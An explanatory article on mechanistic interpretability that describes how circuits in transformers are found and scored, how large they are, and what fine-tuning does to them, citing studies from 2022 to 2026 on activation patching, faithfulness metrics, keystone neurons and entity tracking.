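# Preserving Identified Circuits in Neural Networks Through Fine-Tuning

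## Circuits, fine-tuning and forgetting

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The weights, the numbers that govern those steps, are learned in training rather than designed individually. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to work out what the steps do. They can sometimes trace a single behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, to a small set of parts of the network, which they call a circuit.

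Developers often train a network further after researchers have studied it, using material such as legal contracts or computer code. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the network's weights, and a circuit identified beforehand may not survive intact. That matters most for behaviour people want to keep, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with a harmful request. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to preserve circuits, either by preventing their weights from changing or by holding their outputs steady. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from small or mid-sized open models, whose weights anyone can download.

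### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The model then converts the final vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

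The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. A layer reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the stream after that layer's attention part has written to it. If we expand the equation back to the first layer, the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything written to it since. Researchers can therefore remove one part's contribution and leave the others in the sum. For the same reason, a change in an early layer reaches every later layer.

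Two kinds of component write to the stream, attention heads and feed-forward layers (MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value at each position. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into proportions that sum to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and writes the mixture to the stream through a fourth matrix. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a wider one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original width. Each entry of the wider vector is a neuron.

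A component is any part of a network that can be studied alone, such as a head, a neuron or a weight matrix. Its activation is the number or vector it outputs for a given input. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

### Finding a circuit

Researchers looking for a circuit first represent the network as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges even in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that reproduces a stated behaviour when the activations of the rest are replaced with neutral ones.

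The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper tests GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". It measures the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

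The search needs a second, corrupted prompt that resembles the first but lacks the information that determines the answer. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely answers.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store all its activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite the activation on one edge with the stored corrupted value, and let everything downstream recompute. This is activation patching.
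3. Measure how far the score moves. If it moves by more than a chosen threshold, keep the edge.
4. Repeat for the other edges. The edges that remain are the candidate circuit.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated these steps in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards, deleting each edge whose removal shifts the model's predictions by less than the threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

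ACDC has to run the model once for every edge it tests, which takes a lot of compute in a large network. Edge attribution patching instead estimates the effect of patching an edge by multiplying the difference between the corrupted and clean activations by the gradient, the slope of the model's loss at that point. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the edges, and the researcher keeps the top k, as in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). The estimate fails where the slope is near zero at the clean input even though the activation matters. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, which gave better circuits on most of their tasks. On the name task, both approximations levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits found by actual patching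 passed 80%.

The circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand for the name task works almost like a small program. One group of heads acts at the second "John" and writes the position of the first into the stream. Another group carries that signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that the last group, the "name movers", gives to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary", the name they still attend to. The full circuit has 26 heads, including some backups that take over only when the main name movers are removed.

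### What a faithfulness score measures

A candidate circuit still has to pass a test. The researcher corrupts every edge outside the circuit, runs the clean prompt, and checks whether the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the resulting score, faithfulness, as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the task score (here the logit difference), C the circuit, N the whole network, and ∅ the network with every component ablated. Ablation means removing a component's contribution. Suppose the whole network scores 3.5, the fully ablated one 0.5 and the circuit 2.9. Then f is 2.4 divided by 3.0, or 0.8. Zero means that the circuit recovers nothing, and one means that it matches the full model. A circuit can also score above one, because some heads push against the right answer and a circuit may leave them out.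 Wang and colleagues used the simpler ratio of the two logit differences, without the subtraction, and their 26 heads reached 87%.

Faithfulness shows that a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on each component. To test a component, one ablates it alone and leaves the rest of the network running. The component is load-bearing if this measurably harms the behaviour. The two tests can give different results when backup heads compensate for the ablated ones. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

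The score also depends on the ablation method. A researcher can set an activation to zero, replace it with its average over many prompts, add random noise, or substitute its value from a corrupted prompt. Zeroing is the crudest choice because later layers may rely on a component's usual output as a constant, so removing it can break the network for reasons unrelated to the task. Averaging and substitution remove only what varies between prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. Small, reasonable-looking changes to the procedure often moved the scores of published circuits a good deal. The paper concludes that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. So a reported drop in a circuit's faithfulness after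 fine-tuning means little unless the prompts, ablation and scoring method were identical before and after.

The threshold is another arbitrary choice. Mueller and colleagues avoid it by building circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measuring the area under the resulting faithfulness curve. They also report the area between the curve and the line at one, which counts overshooting as an error. In a later competition on the benchmark, the entries that worked particularly well combined several methods or filtered out components whose contribution was unstable (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

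Comparing two circuits by their components can be misleading. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found a node overlap of 0.58 between the circuit for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for matching a capital to its country, counted as shared nodes divided by all nodes in either. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The same caution should apply to one circuit before and after fine-tuning, since a matching list of heads is weak evidence that they still do the same work.

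### Features that share neurons

Attention heads and MLP layers are coarse units, but single neurons are not a natural finer unit because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to unrelated things even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

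Researchers try to undo the overlap with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on the activations of one layer. It expands each activation into a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each nonzero number. Each entry is an SAE latent and ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as text in French. The latents can then replace whole heads as the nodes of a circuit.

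Researchers disagree about how well SAE latents pick out the variables a network represents. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE latents were no better than plain neurons for locating a specific variable in a model's activations, and that a method that learns its directions from labelled examples did best. It's safer to treat a latent as a candidate for what the network represents, and to test it by intervention like any other component.

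### Fine-tuning

The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, even if it has already learned to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example inputs paired with desired outputs. For each pair, the training procedure measures how improbable the desired output is under the model, computes which direction of change in each weight would make that output more probable, and moves the weights a small step in that direction. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. The procedure does not distinguish weights in a circuit someone wants to preserve from any others.

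Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the network computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-16 correction, LoRA trains about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. The low rank limits the form of the change, but the correction can still be large enough to alter what the matrix does.

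Reinforcement learning trains a model without examples of the desired outputs. The model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second model that imitates human ratings. The procedure specifies only the score, not how the network should compute its answers.

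All these methods can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. This happens because the old and new abilities share weights and the training loss covers only the new task, so an update can improve the new task while harming the old ones. Researchers track both retention, the performance on the old tasks after fine-tuning, and acquisition, the performance on the new one. Neither is informative alone. For example, a model that is barely fine-tuned has nearly perfect retention but learns nothing. Researchers therefore have to measure how much any protective method reduces acquisition, including older methods such as elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

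### Weights, activations and function

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network's learned parameters as implementing an algorithm that turns input into output by transforming activations step by step. On this view, "preserving a circuit" could mean preserving its weights, its activations or its function. Weights can be frozen during fine-tuning, and activations can be kept close to the base model's by adding a training penalty when they drift. Preserving the function means keeping the mapping from what the circuit receives to what it contributes, over all the inputs on which the behaviour matters. People normally want to preserve the function, but they can directly access only the weights and activations.

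A circuit's weights and activations can change independently during fine-tuning. Suppose an upstream part of the network multiplies a signal s by 3 and the circuit multiplies the result by 2, so the circuit's activation is 6s. If the circuit's weight is frozen at 2 and fine-tuning changes the upstream weight to 1, the circuit still doubles its input, but its activation is now 2s, and any later layer that relied on 6s receives a different value. If fine-tuning instead changes the upstream weight to 2 and the circuit's weight to 3, the activation is still 6s, even though both weights have changed.

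Penalizing changes in a circuit's activation may not preserve what the circuit computes on other inputs. Suppose the penalty applies only to training prompts on which s equals 1. A circuit that has come to compute 6s² incurs no penalty, but at s = 2 it returns 24 where the original returned 12. Even if the activation stays the same, a later layer whose weights have changed may use it differently.

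Real transformers can compute the same function even when their weights and activations change. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes, so rotating its coordinates preserves the computation. In an idealised transformer, one could rotate everything the components write to the stream and adjust every component that reads from it to match. The weights and the stream's activations would look entirely different, but the model would give the same answers.

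LoRA complicates the first step because it freezes the original matrix W but the network runs on W + BA, so a circuit's working weights can differ from the base model's even when its stored weights are identical. What frozen weights guarantee therefore depends on which weights are frozen and what inputs reach them, and steady activations guarantee something only on the inputs that were checked. For any method of preserving a circuit, the question is when keeping one of the three also keeps the others.

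## How much of a network one behaviour needs

To preserve a circuit, a developer needs to know how much of the network it takes up. If a behaviour depends on a few hundred neurons, the developer can protect those and let fine-tuning change the rest, but if it depends on most of the network, protecting it leaves little for fine-tuning to change. Researchers have found good evidence for both cases. Some have found a behaviour controlled by about a hundred neurons. Others have found multiple circuits with little overlap for one behaviour, or small useful contributions from about half of a network's connections.

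Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "the neurons a behaviour uses", which can mean three different things.

### Sufficient, necessary and specific sets

A set of components is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else. It is necessary if ablating only that set harms the behaviour. It is specific if ablating it harms that behaviour much more than it harms others. Most circuit studies test only sufficiency and necessity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) argues that specificity matters too, because a circuit that turns up for every task explains little about any one of them.

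A set of components can have one of these properties without the others. The whole network is sufficient for all of its behaviours but specific to none of them. The table that turns tokens into vectors is necessary for every behaviour but sufficient on its own for hardly any.

Faithfulness measures sufficiency. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, pair it with a score for necessity, called completeness:

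completeness = (m(N∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

N∖C is the network with only the circuit ablated, and the other symbols are the same as in the faithfulness formula. If the whole network scores 3.5, the fully ablated network 0.5, and the network without its circuit 1.1, then completeness is (1.1 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.2. Lower is better, despite the name. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of one and a completeness of zero, because ablating it removes all of the behaviour.

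The second score matters because networks contain redundant components. Suppose heads A and B each write the right answer to the residual stream, and either one is enough. Ablating either head alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one head at a time will conclude that neither contributes. Ablating both destroys the behaviour. The circuit {A} has a perfect faithfulness of one but also a completeness of one, the worst possible, because B still produces the answer when A is ablated. Only {A, B} does well on both scores.

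This is roughly the situation with the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, and it also affects automated searches. If ACDC tests A's edge first, it removes that edge because deleting it does no harm, and then has to keep B's. In the opposite order, it keeps A's. Either result is sufficient for the task, but neither fully describes how the network does it. To preserve a behaviour, a developer may need to keep only one sufficient set intact. Checking that fine-tuning has removed a behaviour is harder, because the developer has to rule out every such set.

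### A hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

The clearest evidence for small circuits in an ordinary language model comes from Arora and colleagues, who studied subject-verb agreement ("The parents" takes "are", not "is") in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They used four sentence templates, some of which put a distracting noun between subject and verb. They scored every MLP neuron on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced the activations of the rest with averages, and measured the logit difference on 40 new pairs.

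About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. With the best scoring method, about 200 neurons out of several hundred thousand gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, so that set is both sufficient and necessary on this task.

Earlier studies had found neuron circuits much larger than this, and Arora and colleagues trace the difference to where neurons are measured and how they are scored. Earlier comparisons with SAE latents used the MLP's final output. Measuring the wide vector inside the MLP instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the nonlinear function acting on each entry of the wide vector separately, which encourages training to align its computations with single neurons. Nothing similar encourages alignment with the output's axes. For scoring, they used relevance patching, which takes gradients through a copy of the model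 whose nonlinear steps are held at their values for the current input. This closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE latents, and it needed one backward pass instead of the ten needed by the averaged gradients they compared it with.

The figure of 200 is limited because it leaves out attention heads, counts the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units, and comes from short template sentences. Faithfulness and completeness on one task do not show whether the same neurons are also used for other tasks, so the experiment gives no evidence of specificity.

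### Networks trained to have small circuits

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a way to train transformers so that their circuits are small from the start. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream.

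The models learned to predict Python code. The team wrote 20 test tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they trained an on-off switch for every node to reach a target loss with as few nodes as possible, and fixed the deleted nodes at their average activation. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuits were sufficient for the tasks, and they were also necessary, because ablating them alone badly damaged performance.

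The quote circuit is small enough to describe in full. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quote. One marks its presence, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer finds the marked position and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing quote. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text but others did not, so even this circuit is not used only for closing quotes.

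These results show that training can produce small, interpretable circuits, but not that ordinary networks contain them. If anything, the 16-fold gap suggests that an ordinary network uses many more connections for the same simple task. Gao and colleagues also describe their models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and they had trouble scaling them past tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable.

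Drori (2026) later reproduced the main results in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, but presented evidence that the extracted circuits do not match what the full sparse model computes. In principle, this can happen whenever a search rewards both small size and low task loss, because the smallest subnetwork that gets the answers right may compute them differently from the full network.

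### Neurons that every task needs

A very small set of neurons can also be necessary for reasons that have little to do with any one behaviour. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call keystone neurons. They count every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention, which gives 1,245,184 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

Their search uses only four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and multilingual ability. As the model answers each prompt, the researchers record every neuron's average activation size over the answer. Within each block of each layer, they select the neurons with the highest averages for each prompt, then keep only those selected for all four. Finally, they zero increasing numbers of the remaining neurons, starting with the top-ranked, until the model fails.

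In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing 90 selected neurons, or 0.0072% of the total, reduced the scores on all four test sets to zero. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from about 12 to 522. Zeroing 90 random neurons left the scores almost unchanged (0.706 against 0.713 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam). The other model families collapsed in the same way. In the Llama model, the neurons identified using five separate sets of prompts overlapped by 97% on average.

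MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed would get about a quarter of them right. A score of zero suggests that the damaged models had stopped giving usable answers, which makes the experiment poor evidence about where knowledge or arithmetic resides. Ji and colleagues partly answer the usual objection to zeroing by substituting the neurons' average activations, which caused the same collapse. The random controls were less clean in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, where zeroing random neurons cut the mathematics score from 0.942 to 0.638.

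Keystone neurons are therefore necessary for nearly everything the model does but not specific to any one task, as expected of neurons chosen for being active on four unrelated prompts. There is also no sign that they are sufficient for a task. Ji and colleagues later fine-tuned only these neurons, but that experiment tests where a model can learn, not what the neurons compute.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

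Searching for "the" circuit assumes that there is only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues tested this assumption on the name task in GPT-2 small in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). They first trained switches on the network's edges to find a circuit that did the task with every other edge set to zero. Then they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing any edge from the first circuit.

Both circuits produced the right name every time. The first had 1,158 edges and the second 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is about twice what chance would give. Across 20 such searches, the total set of edges used kept growing while the set common to all the circuits kept shrinking. One circuit had only three edges, and the search still found good alternatives when any one of them was excluded.

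Chen and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms for a task coexist in normal operation, and are not just backups that activate after damage. The evidence that several circuits are each sufficient for the task is strong, but their own figures complicate the claim that the circuits are independent. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give. Yet 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. If the second circuit were a true spare, like head B in the example above, the model should still have been able to do the task. Perhaps the 96 shared edges carry something both circuits need, or perhaps the remaining edges outweigh the second circuit's contribution to the right answer. The search also favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-2 small contains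 many subnetworks capable of the task, but not how many of them the intact model relies on.

Circuits for the same task also differ when nobody is trying to make them differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens in the prompt were. The model saw a sequence such as "A B C D" and later "A B C", and had to produce D. They ran ACDC three times on each of four frequency bands and on a mixed control, in each of five models from the open Pythia family (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

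The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger. To see whether they computed different things, the researchers ran each circuit on the other bands' prompts. Edges found for only one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs of the search on the same band also gave different edges. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two different rules, and the same tests detected two mechanisms. They concluded that the search draws from a class of interchangeable circuits, and that a different list of edges is weak evidence of a different computation.

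Bayat Makou and colleagues found a shared core and Chen and colleagues found near-zero overlap, possibly because only Chen and colleagues penalised overlap. Changing only the prompts leaves a common part in place, but a search that penalises overlap can find circuits that avoid most of it. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A researcher can look for that common part directly. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete examples at random from the set that defines a behaviour, rerun the search on what remains, and repeat many times. They keep a component only if the fraction of runs that select it exceeds a threshold τ. If p is the probability of deleting each example, the choice provably stays the same, at a stated statistical confidence, when someone adds, removes or replaces up to

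r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

examples in the original set, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ and p both at 0.9, r is 4. On language tasks in GPT-2 small the stable circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones at equal or better accuracy. That makes them a better target for protection, though the guarantee concerns the search and its examples. A stable circuit can still miss a redundant route that the search consistently ignores.

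### Interference between connections

Superposition is another reason to expect that most of a network matters to any one behaviour. A neuron that helps with one behaviour probably carries part of several others, so a necessary set will rarely be specific to that behaviour. The connections between features also share the limited width of the residual stream. As a result, unrelated features can end up strongly connected because their directions overlap, an effect Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

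Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such connections in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied out its matrices to get about 331 million "virtual" weights, which the network never stores separately. Each is the direct effect of a token, position or feature on a unit it feeds. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token. In the training text "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect. Other contributions normally outweigh it.

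For each virtual weight, they measured how much removing it changes the model's predictions and whether it makes them better or worse. The results support both sides of the dispute. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, for a model whose final training loss was about 3.3. Yet 47.6% of the weights in a random sample improved predictions on average, though often by a tiny amount. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%.

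The share of weights that count as load-bearing depends heavily on how much harm removing them must cause. Tens of per cent qualify if any measurable harm to the model's overall prediction is enough, but only a few per cent do if the harm must be large. These are estimates for a very small model, and they assume that the effects of removing individual weights are roughly additive.

Interference might also matter for fine-tuning, although Turner and colleagues studied a fixed model and did not test this. A harmful connection does no damage as long as other contributions outweigh it. Fine-tuning that weakens those contributions could let the connection damage the model's behaviour, even if it never changed itself.

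### Small circuits that together fill the network

Simple arithmetic shows that a network can use few neurons for each task and still use nearly all of them. Suppose every task uses a random 1% of the neurons, chosen independently of the other tasks. The chance that a given neuron escapes one task is 0.99, and the chance that it escapes n tasks is 0.99ⁿ. The share of neurons that at least one task uses is therefore

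1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 63% for 100 tasks and 95% for 300. Someone who studies one task will find 99% of the network idle. Someone who removes neurons and tests the model on all 300 tasks will find that almost every neuron does something.

The same calculation applies to preserving circuits. With 100 tasks, about 63% of the neurons in any one task's set also serve at least one of the other 99. Comparing only two circuits would miss most of this overlap, because any two tasks share on average only 1% of their neurons, and would suggest that a developer can safely alter one circuit without touching the other. Freezing the neurons of all 300 tasks would freeze 95% of the network.

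Real tasks don't use independent sets of neurons. Every language task requires reading the words, following the grammar and producing a well-formed answer, so all of them will share some neurons, with keystone neurons as the extreme case. Related tasks also share steps, such as the addition needed for arithmetic in both word problems and spreadsheet formulas. Sharing reduces the total number of neurons the tasks need, but damage to the shared neurons harms more tasks. If half of each task's 1% were a core common to all of them, 100 tasks would cover about 40% of the neurons instead of 63%, and damage to the core, 0.5% of the network, would harm all 100.

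Li and Subramani measured how much tasks share components. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles, the name task and school science questions, from five models with two to four billion parameters. They took the top-scoring 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples per task, and defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its examples. They compared ablating each circuit with ablating an equal number of random components of the same types, and with ablating the circuits of the other tasks.

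With whole attention heads and MLP layers as the units, circuits were consistent across a task's examples but not specific to the task. When components were scored with the averaged-gradient form of edge attribution patching, the task circuit covered a median of 89% of each example's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. The circuits of two different tasks shared 56% of the components found in either. Much of this overlap came from MLP layers, which make up a small fraction of the components but a large part of the circuits.

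Single neurons gave the opposite result. Ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons, and overlap was high only between closely related tasks. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of each example's circuit. Different examples of the same task therefore share a small set of neurons but otherwise use largely different ones, so a task doesn't have the single fixed 1% assumed in the arithmetic.

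The scoring method mattered even more than the task. For the same task, averaged gradients and relevance patching produced circuits that shared only 23% of their components, while the circuits for two different tasks shared 56% when both were found with averaged gradients. Any claim that a behaviour uses a given percentage of a network needs to specify the scoring method and the unit counted.

### Training can shrink a circuit

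The percentage also depends on how the network was trained, even when its behaviour stays nearly the same. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trains an existing model so that one behaviour runs through fewer edges. The procedure works in rounds:

1. Score the edges still in the circuit and remove the lowest 30%, so that they carry activations from a corrupted prompt.
2. Train a LoRA correction until the model, working through the edges that remain, again gives the original model's output probabilities.
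3. Keep the cut only if task accuracy stays within five percentage points and perplexity on other text within 5%. Otherwise undo it and try one half as large.

He tested four behaviours, including the name task and subject-verb agreement, in eight models of up to four billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the best one found by searching the unmodified model at comparable accuracy, by a factor of 8.1 on average. To check that the gain came from training, he ran the same search without changing any weights, and the circuits were larger in 29 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 7.4. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task, followed by a search, roughly halved the circuit. Only the condensed behaviour became easier to locate, while the circuits for the other three stayed the same size.

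The smaller, condensed circuits also made redundancy easier to measure. In the circuits found in the unmodified models, the median share of edges whose removal alone lowered accuracy by five points was zero. In the condensed circuits it was still only 2.5% to 15%, depending on the task. Every condensed circuit tested for pairwise effects contained at least one pair of edges whose joint removal had a different effect from the sum of their separate removals. Ablating one edge at a time would therefore have missed most of what either kind of circuit depends on.

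*Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for behaviours added by fine-tuning, including refusal of harmful requests and a Shakespearean style. The researchers tried to confine the weight changes from fine-tuning to as few channels as possible. Adjusting these changes while selecting the channels gave 2.4 to 2.9 times the sparsity of selecting channels alone.

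These results suggest that circuit size is not a fixed property of a behaviour, so a circuit map made before fine-tuning can go out of date even if the behaviour doesn't change. However, Senthil Kumar counts edges and not the computation inside each head or MLP, so some computation may have moved into the remaining components. Perplexity on text not used in the procedure also rose by a median of 9%. Still, the condensed edges were mostly ones that already ranked high in the original model, which suggests that training strengthened existing routes more than it created new ones.

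## What ordinary fine-tuning does to existing circuits

Unlike condensation, which shrinks a circuit on purpose, any change that ordinary fine-tuning makes to existing circuits is a side effect of learning something else. Two early studies, from 2023 and 2024, found that existing circuits and abilities mostly survive fine-tuning. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found far more change, although they looked at different tasks and often measured different things.

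### The entity-tracking circuit

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which thing is where. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and end with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple".

"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" compares Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was trained further on user conversations, Goat-7B on arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic with full fine-tuning. None of the three was trained specifically on the paper's test task, which is to name the object in a given box after reading what each box contains. The two arithmetic models still did much better on it than Llama-7B, with 82% accuracy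 against 66%.

The researchers first found the circuit in Llama-7B. It has 72 attention heads in four groups:

- Structure readers act at the first mention of the box in question and collect information about that part of the list.
- Position detectors act at the second mention and work out where in the list the right object is.
- Position transmitters carry that position to the end of the prompt.
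- Value fetchers attend to the object at that position and copy it.

The model therefore finds the apple by its place in the list, and the name of the box matters only for finding the place.

They then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average. In Vicuna the 72 heads alone reached 65% accuracy, against 67% for the whole model. In Goat they reached 73% and in FLoat 72%, against 82% for both whole models. Random sets of 72 heads got almost nothing right. Fine-tuning preserved the old circuit and improved it, since in both arithmetic models the 72 heads alone were more accurate than the whole original Llama-7B.

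Fine-tuning also added heads to the circuit. When the researchers searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original 72. The added heads did the same four jobs as the originals. The researchers left every MLP layer switched on throughout these tests, so the evidence for persistence covers only attention heads, and changes inside the MLPs could have gone unnoticed.

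### Cross-model activation patching

To find out which part of the circuit had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching keeps the model fixed and changes the prompt. The cross-model version keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model:

1. Choose a group of heads, such as the value fetchers.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and store the outputs of those heads.
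3. Run the base model on the same prompt, but overwrite the outputs of the same heads with the stored ones, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Repeat over many prompts and compare the accuracy with that of each model running normally.

If replacing the outputs of the base model's heads with stored outputs from a fine-tuned model raises the base model's accuracy, the stored outputs contain something useful that its own heads did not produce. Replacing only the outputs of the value fetchers raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models, and replacing those of the position transmitters gave a substantial part of the gain.

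Accuracy rose, so the two models must encode this information in much the same way. If fine-tuning had changed the directions in which the heads write, the later layers of Llama-7B would have received vectors they could not use.

The result is weaker evidence of where the improvement arose. A value fetcher's output depends on everything earlier in the fine-tuned model, so patching it also brings in any improvement made upstream. The experiment shows that the gain is present by that step, which also writes the answer. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both the added heads and better encoding in the original ones contribute. They studied one task and three fine-tuned models, and caution that more of both are needed to learn whether this kind of persistence is typical.

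### A wrapper over intact abilities

The other early study, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023), used small artificial tasks to ask whether fine-tuning gives a model new abilities or only adjusts the ones it has. According to Prakash and colleagues, the experiments used transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a hand-written program into network weights. Researchers know the original computation in such a network and do not have to infer it.

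The study found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying abilities. It typically added a thin transformation on top of them, called a wrapper, which made the abilities appear to have changed. Suppose a network counts how often a letter appears in a text, and fine-tuning teaches it to always answer "zero". Fine-tuning could destroy the counting, but a smaller change would be to keep it and multiply the result by zero at the end. Either change would produce the same answers, but after the second, the count could still be found inside the network.

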